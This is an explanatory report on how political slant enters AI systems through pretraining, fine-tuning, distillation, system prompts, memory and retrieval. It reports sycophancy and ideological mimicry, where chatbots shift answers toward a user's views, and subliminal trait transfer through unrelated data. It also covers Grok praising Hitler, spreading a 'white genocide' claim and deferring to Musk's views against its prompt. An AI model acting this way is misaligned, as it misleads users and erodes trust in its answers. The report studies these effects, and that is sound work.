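In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the hypothesis and tested it on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it for two tasks, inferring people's occupations from some 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed and recognizing rude comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For the biographies, they measured upstream bias by comparing the probabilities the model gave to sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse". They measured downstream bias by comparing how often the fine-tuned classifier recognized surgeons, for example, when the original biography used "she" and when it used "he".

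Steed and colleagues changed the upstream bias by adding random noise to the model, applying an algorithm that removes stereotyped associations and, in one condition, skipping pretraining altogether, but the classifier's errors hardly changed. It still recognized the "he" surgeons 1.3 times as often as the "she" surgeons, however strong the correction. Across the 28 occupations, the biases of the pretrained and the never-pretrained classifier correlated at 0.93. In a regression, a 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's relative accuracy on them, while a large cut in upstream bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

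So the fine-tuning data seem to dominate, but they are not easy to fix. When the researchers balanced the biographies by pronoun, the pretrained classifier kept nearly the same biases. They also removed every mention of groups such as gay or Jewish people from the comments. A model without pretraining then lost its pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09 with the original), but the pretrained one kept it (0.93) and labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Where the fine-tuning data contained no examples about a group, the classifier relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

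Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), of the bank Wells Fargo, repeated both tasks with a similar model, BERT, in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. Balancing the biographies failed again, presumably because it left words like "mother" in place. Deleting the 75 common words that BERT associated most closely with "he" and "she" before fine-tuning reduced the bias for every occupation. On the Wikipedia comments, however, deleting the mentions of groups again helped only a model without pretraining, so the results don't fully support the paper's title.

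A correction made upstream can also last. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech on half of a set of posts from the social network Gab, and penalized it for relying on group names such as "Muslim". They then fine-tuned it on the other half without the penalty. On template sentences, its score for uneven false alarms across groups was 10.0, compared with 17.7 for a model trained in both stages without the penalty. Applying the penalty in the final stage worked better, with a score of 4.8. The early correction made little difference on the Gab posts themselves. More of the change survived than in Steed and colleagues' work, possibly because Jin and colleagues changed how the model performed the task it would later be fine-tuned for, whereas Steed and colleagues changed its general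 word associations.

### Why a bias can outlast data that lack it

Research on image classifiers at first seemed to support the hypothesis. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, to plant a bias. They trained a classifier on the collection, then adapted it to other collections where the square never appeared. Pasting the square onto a new image still made the adapted classifier more likely to misclassify it. Retraining every layer instead of only the last weakened the effect but did not remove it. More natural associations also persisted. After training on pictures in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people, a classifier still treated people as a sign of a dog, even when the researchers retrained it on pictures without people.

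They explain this with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies an input x by weights w and converts the result into a probability, σ(w·x). For an example with the correct label y, each training step changes the weights in proportion to

(σ(w·x) − y) · x

The part in brackets is a single number, the size of the error, so every change to the weights is a multiple of the example. If no example contains anything like a yellow square, training doesn't change the weights that respond to yellow squares, and the classifier stays as sensitive to them as before. The argument is exact only for this simple classifier, but the larger networks behaved much as it predicts. When Salman and colleagues scattered yellow squares at random over the new training images, the bias disappeared if all layers could change, but some of it remained if only the last layer could.

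Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, retrained all layers in every experiment and found that models inherited less bias. They trained one model to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and three comparison models on traits such as wearing a hat. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 images to recognize one of 11 further attributes, and compared its false positives for women and for men. The gender model produced a more biased classifier than the comparison models for four attributes, including blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven. They tested two attributes with increasing amounts of fine-tuning data, and the inherited difference faded at about 512 images for one and 4,096 for the other. Small changes to the fine-tuning data also reduced bias. In one case, raising the share of women from 20 to 30% among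 the images with an attribute cut the bias almost in half, with no loss of accuracy.

Wang and Russakovsky think they reached a different conclusion because Salman and colleagues had frozen layers. That can be only part of the reason, since the yellow square kept some influence even after full retraining, as long as the new images lacked the square. The celebrity photographs, by contrast, showed both men and women with the attribute, so they contained evidence that could correct the model.

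### From partisan text to content moderation

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) traced political slant from pretraining through fine-tuning. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text, either from news sites or from Reddit, after removing likely hate speech. They then fine-tuned each version identically, on the same labelled examples, to detect hate speech or misinformation, so that only the partisan text differed.

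Training RoBERTa on partisan text moved it on the Political Compass, though usually not far. The biggest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took it from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. The average change on that scale was 1.60 for the Reddit corpora and 0.64 for the news corpora. Training for longer, or on more partisan text, did not push the model to the extremes.

After fine-tuning, the classifiers' overall hate speech scores were within about a point of one another, but differences appeared when Feng and colleagues separated the results by targeted group.

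| Extra pretraining text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Both left-leaning versions did better than both right-leaning ones at recognizing hate speech against Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people, Asians, Latinos and women, and worse at recognizing it against white people. Feng and colleagues say right-leaning models also do better for men, but those results are mixed, since the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored lowest of all. They do not give margins of error for individual groups. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the pattern holds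 across six groups, but the gaps are only one or two points.

In misinformation detection, the classifiers were stricter with sources from the opposing political side. Both right-leaning versions missed a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime that both left-leaning ones caught. The reverse happened with a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint. Training on right-leaning text also lowered overall accuracy on this task, from 88.8% for unmodified RoBERTa to between 86.0% and 86.5%.

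The slant therefore survived fine-tuning on 20,000 to 130,000 labelled examples, but became much weaker. Even a shift of six points on a 20-point political scale left only small differences in the finished classifiers. The partisan text came at the end of pretraining, like the scripted news in Waight and colleagues' experiment, and this timing probably exaggerates its influence.

Whether fine-tuning removes a slant seems to depend mainly on whether the new data contain enough relevant examples. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of biographies that bore directly on the stereotypes they measured, and the upstream model made little difference. Salman and colleagues' new images contained no yellow squares, and the model kept its old association with them. Feng and colleagues' data covered the slanted subject but left room for judgment in borderline cases, and a small part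 of the slant remained.

By this reasoning, a company that fine-tunes a model on questions about phone bills will leave the model's political slant largely in place, because the training data contains almost no political content that could correct it. Customers will rarely see the slant unless they ask about something political, such as a strike at the phone company. A publisher that fine-tunes a model on thousands of its own news summaries is more likely to replace the model's original slant with that of its editors. Both predictions go beyond the evidence, which comes from classifiers that choose among fixed labels, because a chatbot writing freely can express a slant in many more ways.

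### DeepSeek's censorship in distilled models

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a natural test of distillation when it released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. Anyone can download R1's weights, and the model avoids sensitive Chinese topics even when it runs on a private computer. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly and that three American models did not flag as harmful. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock reply favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. It refused the rest outright.

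DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues gave all of them the same prompts. The distilled models refused or gave a stock reply to between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts, mostly those about the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, did so for 13.4%.

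These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast with R1, whose rate is 100% only because the researchers kept the prompts that it censored. But the loss in distillation is far too large for this selection to explain. A more serious limitation is that the researchers counted only refusals and stock replies, so a distilled model that answered at length but presented the government's view would not be counted as censored. The Qwen models that DeepSeek started from may already have had such a slant. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) links an internal feature, meaning a recurring pattern of activity, to alignment with the Chinese government in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and a Qwen3 model.

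Naseh and colleagues tested whether distillation could transfer R1's censorship. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan. With ten censored examples, the model censored 82% of its answers, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the ten examples all used the same refusal sentence, the rate was 98.5%. Scores on three tests of mathematics and science changed little, so a developer who checked only those would not notice the censorship. It also spread to Chinese topics that the added examples had not mentioned.

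Distillation evidently passes on a behaviour when the teacher's examples display it, even if those examples make up just 1% of the data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples presumably contained very few answers on Chinese politics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites this research as showing that R1's censorship transfers to the models distilled from it, but the measured rates suggest otherwise.

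Perplexity, an AI search company, showed that fine-tuning can also remove the censorship. It retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues found no refusals or stock replies in R1-1776's answers to their 10,030 prompts. The success of retraining on the censored topics themselves is consistent with the experiments on classifiers.

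### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing political examples from a teacher's output may still not prevent a student from acquiring its slant. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to it. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When asked about animals, the student sometimes favoured cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open Qwen model.

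According to Cloud and colleagues, the trait transfers because the teacher and the student began as the same model. The instruction or training that gives the teacher its trait slightly changes all of its output, including numbers. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate this output, it becomes more like the teacher in general and picks up the trait too. The same numbers should not have this effect on a student with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this view, since preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction.

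Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting model is not strictly necessary for transfer. They trained many pairs of small models under different settings, and counted a run as a transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. Each pairing produced far more transfers than chance would.

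| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

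Transfer between unlike models was thus rare and usually slight, though the rise reached 61 points in one run between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor text order. An experiment that tries only a few traits and settings could easily miss it, which may explain the null result for OLMo and Qwen. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer when they retrained all of a model's weights. The effect is therefore not limited to low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of added weights, contrary to the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

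Part of the signal was in the frequencies of the numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that kept only those frequencies, they still got 40 to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo. A filter for words about animals or politics would remove nothing from such data. Transfer was also more consistent and needed less training when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text.

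Numbers are an artificial case, and more varied material may carry a trait further. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions, as in ordinary distillation. But these experiments are about favourite animals, and Tang and colleagues' models are far smaller than any commercial assistant. Whether a slant on taxation or immigration would transfer this way is still a guess. The risk is probably greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for another version of it. DeepSeek's distilled models had different starting points from R1, which is another reason to expect little hidden transfer there.

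### Products built on Chinese models

These results matter more as companies build on models whose slant is well documented. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% of new adapted models shared on the website Hugging Face in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's models fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. By late 2025, Alibaba counted more than 170,000 models based on Qwen, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and open source Chinese AI models are taking off* (2025). Qwen's users included Univa, a South Korean firm that processes documents for government departments.

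An adaptation on Hugging Face may have no users, so these numbers overstate Qwen's reach. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites more modest figures from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses. In July 2026, 6.1% of Ramp's customers that spend on AI paid for platforms that provide open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms also offer American open models, and the figure leaves out companies that run a downloaded model themselves.

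Researchers' use of Chinese open models depends heavily on location. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found Qwen in 22.0% of the 2026 papers that used a single family of language models. After statistical adjustment, the share using any Chinese open model was 37.1% for papers from Chinese institutions and 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China.

A product's users may not know which model it contains. The American company Cursor built its coding tool Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Developers also train their own models on text from Chinese ones. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

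Tests in 2026 still found a slant in the upstream models. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and in English. An answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so one that described both governments' positions could fail. Kimi K2.5 passed two questions in Chinese and one in English, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either language. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China and attributed part of two Chinese laboratories' low scores to censorship. It also distinguishes refusals by a model from censorship by the provider that runs it, and only the refusals carry over to a downloaded copy.

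The reports on Composer 2 and Inkling show where the models came from, but not how they answer questions about Taiwan. Composer 2 could well have kept much of Kimi's slant, since training on code would do little to correct it, but programmers will seldom ask a coding tool about Taiwan. Whether Inkling picked up the slant depends on which of Kimi's answers went into the fine-tuning data, since ten examples in a thousand were enough to transfer a slant in Naseh and colleagues' experiment. A direct test would be to ask the upstream model and the finished product the same political questions, running the product with and without its system prompt and filters.

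## What chat applications add: system prompts, memory and personalization

A company can affect what people read without changing a foundation model's weights, through the application it builds around the model. In ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the provider chooses which version of the model answers a question, and may use different versions for different accounts or requests without disclosing it. The application adds a hidden system prompt, the earlier messages in the conversation and, if memory is on, information from past conversations. The model may then call tools such as web search, and filters may block or change the answer before the user sees it. Even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name, approximate location and data on how they use the service, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. With memory on, a commuter who once asked about union dues might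 get a different answer about a train strike than a commuter who never did.

Most audits of political slant bypass the system prompts, memory and personalization that chat apps add. They use the API (application programming interface), through which programmers send text straight to a model. The API is cheaper and easier to automate than an app, and it lets researchers test the model under controlled conditions. But users of the app may see a different slant from the one measured through the API.

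### Differences between the API and the app

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured the gap between app and API for seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, mostly on knowledge and reasoning, with one on social bias and one on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user too readily. Between March and May 2026 they sent each question five times to the app and five times to the closest matching API model, with seconds between the paired requests. They opened a new browser session each time and turned off memory and web search. Gemini's search could not be turned off, so they told it not to search.

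Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval: 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the app, and their answers there were also slightly less consistent across attempts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API.

Some gaps run in the opposite direction from the average. On the social bias benchmark, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.5% through the API and 93.9% in the app, while GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 92.8% to 90.8%, reversing their order. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the systems' API ranking and their app ranking averaged only 0.52. The order changed most on benchmarks where the systems' scores were close, as they are in many comparisons of political slant.

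Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. They added publicly circulating versions of the providers' system prompts, which lowered the consistency of the answers to about the app's level but narrowed the accuracy gap by only 0.1 points. Neither the randomness of the output nor the amount of reasoning explained the gap. The circulating prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and a provider may run a different version of the model in its app under the same name, but outside researchers can't check either possibility.

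None of these benchmarks measures political slant, so 3.4 points is not an estimate of how much an app changes it. The sycophancy benchmark is the most relevant. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, each paired with a version that reverses who was to blame. A model that sides with the writer both times is agreeing with whoever is asking. The systems did this for 20.9% of the pairs through the API and 32.8% in the apps. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the share rose from 27.4% to 55.8%, while GPT-5.3 Instant sided with the writer slightly less often in the app. If apps are similarly agreeable about politics, API audits underestimate how far answers shift towards each user's views.

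Longer conversations produce larger and less predictable gaps between API and app results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. Research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies for behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, whereas GPT-5 showed somewhat more in the app. OpenAI offers the two API versions used in the study specifically for evaluating the app's behaviour. When the researchers retested one of them two months later, its behaviour had reversed. No standard correction can therefore convert an API result into an app result, and either can go out of date without any announcement.

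### Chatbots as voting advisers

Apps and models also differed when asked for voting advice. In Convovo's test, described above, the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined the question that the companies' models had answered, so the tally of the models' picks is weak evidence of the advice voters get from those apps.

Researchers in Denmark tested chatbots in the same role in February and March 2026, around a general election. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, Brandl and colleagues first had models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, fill in the questionnaires that match Danish voters with candidates. The answers placed all the models at or to the left of the political centre. The researchers then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots to recommend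 a party to each.

The recommendations did not simply follow the models' own lean. The chatbots disproportionately chose the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never gave the Conservatives, the Liberals (Venstre) or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. Perhaps parties with a distinctive programme are easier to match to a list of opinions, or perhaps the models, trained mostly on English text, know some Danish parties better than others. Either way, a left-right score would miss this slant toward the parties that stand out to the models. The researchers gave the models no background information, so an app that looked up the parties' programmes could well distribute its recommendations differently.

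Factual errors are a separate problem. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a Washington Post test from October 2026 in which chatbots sometimes invented races or misidentified candidates when asked to write voter guides.

### The effect of memory in real accounts

The project's own audit of 160 ChatGPT users comes closest to what voters see, because it used their accounts. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, participants in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their accounts and recorded the answers. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to support in Texas if you care most about the cost of living.

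The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT words its answer differently each time, so the difference between the two memory-off answers shows how much slant varies by chance. Any further difference between memory-on and memory-off answers can be attributed to personalization. The two AI judges, from OpenAI and Anthropic, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory had been on.

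An answer with memory differed in slant from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side. If the shift is equally large for both parties, memory widens the gap between the answers Democrats and Republicans receive by about 0.2 standard deviations, or less than 0.2 points on the scale. No reader would notice this in a single answer. The slant seems to lie in emphasis, and ChatGPT hardly ever recommended a candidate outright.

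The researchers call these results preliminary and expect some numbers to change. The shift towards the user's side is statistically significant only at the 5% level, and people willing to install such an extension may not be typical users. The AI judges may also misread slant. A constant error would largely cancel out, because the same judges rated both kinds of answer, but they may sometimes have recognized a personalized answer because it mentioned the user's job or home town. Even with memory off, ChatGPT could still see details such as names and locations, so the comparison may understate the full effect of personalization.

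### Ideological mimicry

Even without memory, a model can get clues to a user's politics from the wording of a question. Someone who writes "illegal immigrants" probably holds different views from someone who writes "undocumented migrants". In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether models shift towards the position that such wording suggests, which they call ideological mimicry. They asked ten models, seven open and three closed, about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

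The study had three conditions. The first changed only the contested terms in a question. The second changed the question's premise, so that a question about immigration might start from pressure on public services or from economic growth. The third left the question unchanged and added a short biography of the user. Each answer received a score on a five-point scale of support for one side of the issue.

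Answers differed by an average of 0.74 points with opposing terms and 1.14 with opposing premises. The premise result is harder to interpret, because a model can accept a claim about hospital waiting times without changing its view of immigration policy. Changing only the terms made open models switch sides in 16.9% of matched pairs and closed models in 4.2%. The closed models also differed greatly from one another. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in less than 1%.

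Among the biographical details, only stated ideology had a large effect. Open models' answers to a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points, compared with 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education had little effect, so the models did not simply assume that members of a group share its typical politics.

These shifts are far larger than those in the Princeton audit, even allowing for the different scales. This is probably because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues told the models the user's ideology and required them to take a position, whereas ChatGPT's memory held at most hints about the Princeton participants' politics, and the participants mostly asked for information. The Princeton figures are therefore a better guide to ordinary use, while the larger ones better indicate how far a model can shift when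 the user's politics are clear. Neither study followed users over months, during which an account could collect much clearer signals. The mimicry study also reached the models through APIs, so it did not test how an app's system prompts and filters might weaken or strengthen the effect.

### From a shared slant to polarization

Personalization can give left-wing and right-wing users differently slanted answers without changing the average slant. Suppose a model's default answers lean left by *d*, and personalization moves each answer by *p* towards the user's side. Left-wing users then get answers that lean left by *d* + *p*, and right-wing users get answers that lean left by *d* − *p*. If the two groups are equally large, the average lean is still *d*, but the groups' answers differ by 2*p*. Both groups still get left-leaning answers if *p* is smaller than *d*, but if *p* is larger, right-wing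 users get right-leaning answers.

A common slant (*d*) pushes everyone in the same direction and could shift majority opinion. If the personalized slant (*p*) is large, the same model may hardly move the average but drive the two sides further apart. An audit from a blank account would detect only *d* and miss this polarization.

However, mimicry may not shift answers equally for liberal and conservative users. In the mimicry study, liberal terms and premises shifted answers by 0.74 points from the survey baseline, while conservative ones shifted them by only 0.23 in the other direction. If the public were evenly divided, that imbalance would add about a quarter of a point to the average liberal lean. But when Törnberg and Schimmel varied who seemed to be asking, a conservative asker moved the answers much more than a progressive one. The two studies used different questions and baselines,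 and it remains unclear which way mimicry would move the average.

Providers may have little commercial reason to mirror their users' politics deliberately. In the ratings that Hall describes in Free Systems, Democrats and Republicans each preferred answers slanted their own way to answers slanted the other way, but both rated unslanted answers highest for quality. People might still respond differently to an assistant they use daily than to single answers in a survey. Models could also learn to mirror users' politics without anybody intending it, through training on answers that users like.

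### How xAI changed Grok's answers

The company that runs an application can also override the model's default slant for every user. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk objected and promised to fix the answer by morning. Grok then named low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

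In early July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate. A company can make such a change quickly because it does not have to update the model itself, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI explained to Fortune (2025).

The New York Times measured how system prompts affect Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, under successive prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to judge under the May prompt but associated the left with more violent incidents under the July 6 prompt. By July 11, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly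 those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

The Times reconstructed these versions through the API. Given Wang and colleagues' results, the API's answers may not match word for word what users on X saw, but the method is well suited to isolating the prompts' effect. The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Much of the public Grok's slant therefore came from the application, and a company building its own product on the business version would not have inherited that part.

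The prompts were an imprecise way to control Grok. After the early July change, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI apologized and blamed an outdated instruction for making Grok mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. In May, an employee had added a passage on "white genocide" in South Africa without authorization, and Grok had repeated the claim in public until xAI removed the passage. In February, according to PolitiFact, users had discovered a manipulation that stopped Grok from naming Musk when asked who spreads misinformation.

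Grok sometimes deferred to Musk without being told to. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that Grok 4 searched for his views before answering questions on topics such as immigration, even though its system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. Reading a published system prompt is therefore a useful check on an operator, but it can't reveal every slant in the product.

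### Neutrality rules for the US government's suppliers

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models the United States government buys. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

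In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must include the principles, and an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the system prompt, details of the filters, the results of bias tests and a list of changes made to comply with foreign regulations. A reseller may have to disclose its own prompts, filters and fine-tuning. Where practical, agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights. The memo is not binding for national security systems, and it expires after two years unless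 the budget office extends it.

These optional disclosures cover several layers that an API audit misses. An agency that had only tested the business version of Grok would learn from the public version's prompt why the two answer differently. However, a vendor could argue that publishing a slanted system prompt satisfies the exception for judgments that users can readily see, although few users would ever read the prompt.

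The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, struggled to turn the principles into a contract clause. Its March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that models must not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). That draft asked contractors only to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance. The June draft required them to ensure compliance, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains.

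The version that took effect on October 19 is milder. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, FedScoop's K. Sophie Will (2026) reports that GSA removed most references to the principles and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause does not apply to models that contractors use only internally, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

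The government argues that officials and the public need reliable answers from the models that agencies use, free from hidden social agendas. Americans of both parties prefer unslanted answers, which gives that aim some support. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also wants the government to evaluate models for bias, but objects that "ideological content" means different things to different people and could become a pretext for excluding a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but still leaves some. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. All three spoke to Will (2026) for *'Hallelujah'*.

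Industry's main objection was that many contractors have limited control over the models they resell or host, because other companies developed them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, told GSA that contractors cannot generally guarantee those models' neutrality. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which offers such models on its platform, urged GSA to withdraw the June proposal. The objection is strongest for slants that come from training, since a reseller can't retrain the model, and weaker for system prompts and filters that the reseller adds itself.

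Hall argues in Free Systems that the federal effort came without a way to define or measure bias, and so risks sliding into censorship. He also recalls the Fairness Doctrine, which required American broadcasters from 1949 to 1987 to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid such issues. A vendor facing suspension over a test with no published standard has a similar reason to make its model evasive. A test that also scores helpfulness, as Phan and colleagues' does, could detect that evasiveness.

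## How retrieval dilutes, replaces or adds slant

Without outside documents, a model can answer only from its training and from what the user and the application provide. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it can also draw on documents from the open web, as in Google's AI Overviews or ChatGPT with search switched on, or from a private collection such as a company's manuals. Retrieval lets a model discuss events that happened after its training and cite its sources. The documents may also add a slant of their own, in the same direction as the model's or the opposite one.

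### From the question to the cited answer

If the commuter asks why the train drivers are on strike again, the model decides whether to search and which queries to use. "Train drivers strike demands" and "train strike delays" will return different pages, although neither query is partisan. A model may also search for a particular person's opinion, as Grok 4 did when it looked up Musk's views on immigration.

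A search system then fetches pages from an index and ranks them. It cannot return pages that the index lacks, so an outlet that blocks the programs collecting web text has no influence on the answer. Publishing dozens of free pages gives an organization many chances to be included. Many systems rank pages with an embedder, a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The pages whose numbers are closest to the query's come first. This procedure does not ensure that the top pages represent both sides of a dispute. If the rail company's press release resembles the commuter's question, five rewrites of it may take the first five places.

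Only a few of the fetched pages reach the model, often as short passages, and a passage about a strike can end just before the paragraph with the union's reply. The model then has to reconcile the passages with one another and with what it learned in training. If it associates strikes with pay but the pages describe a dispute about safety, its answer may give safety, pay or both as the cause.

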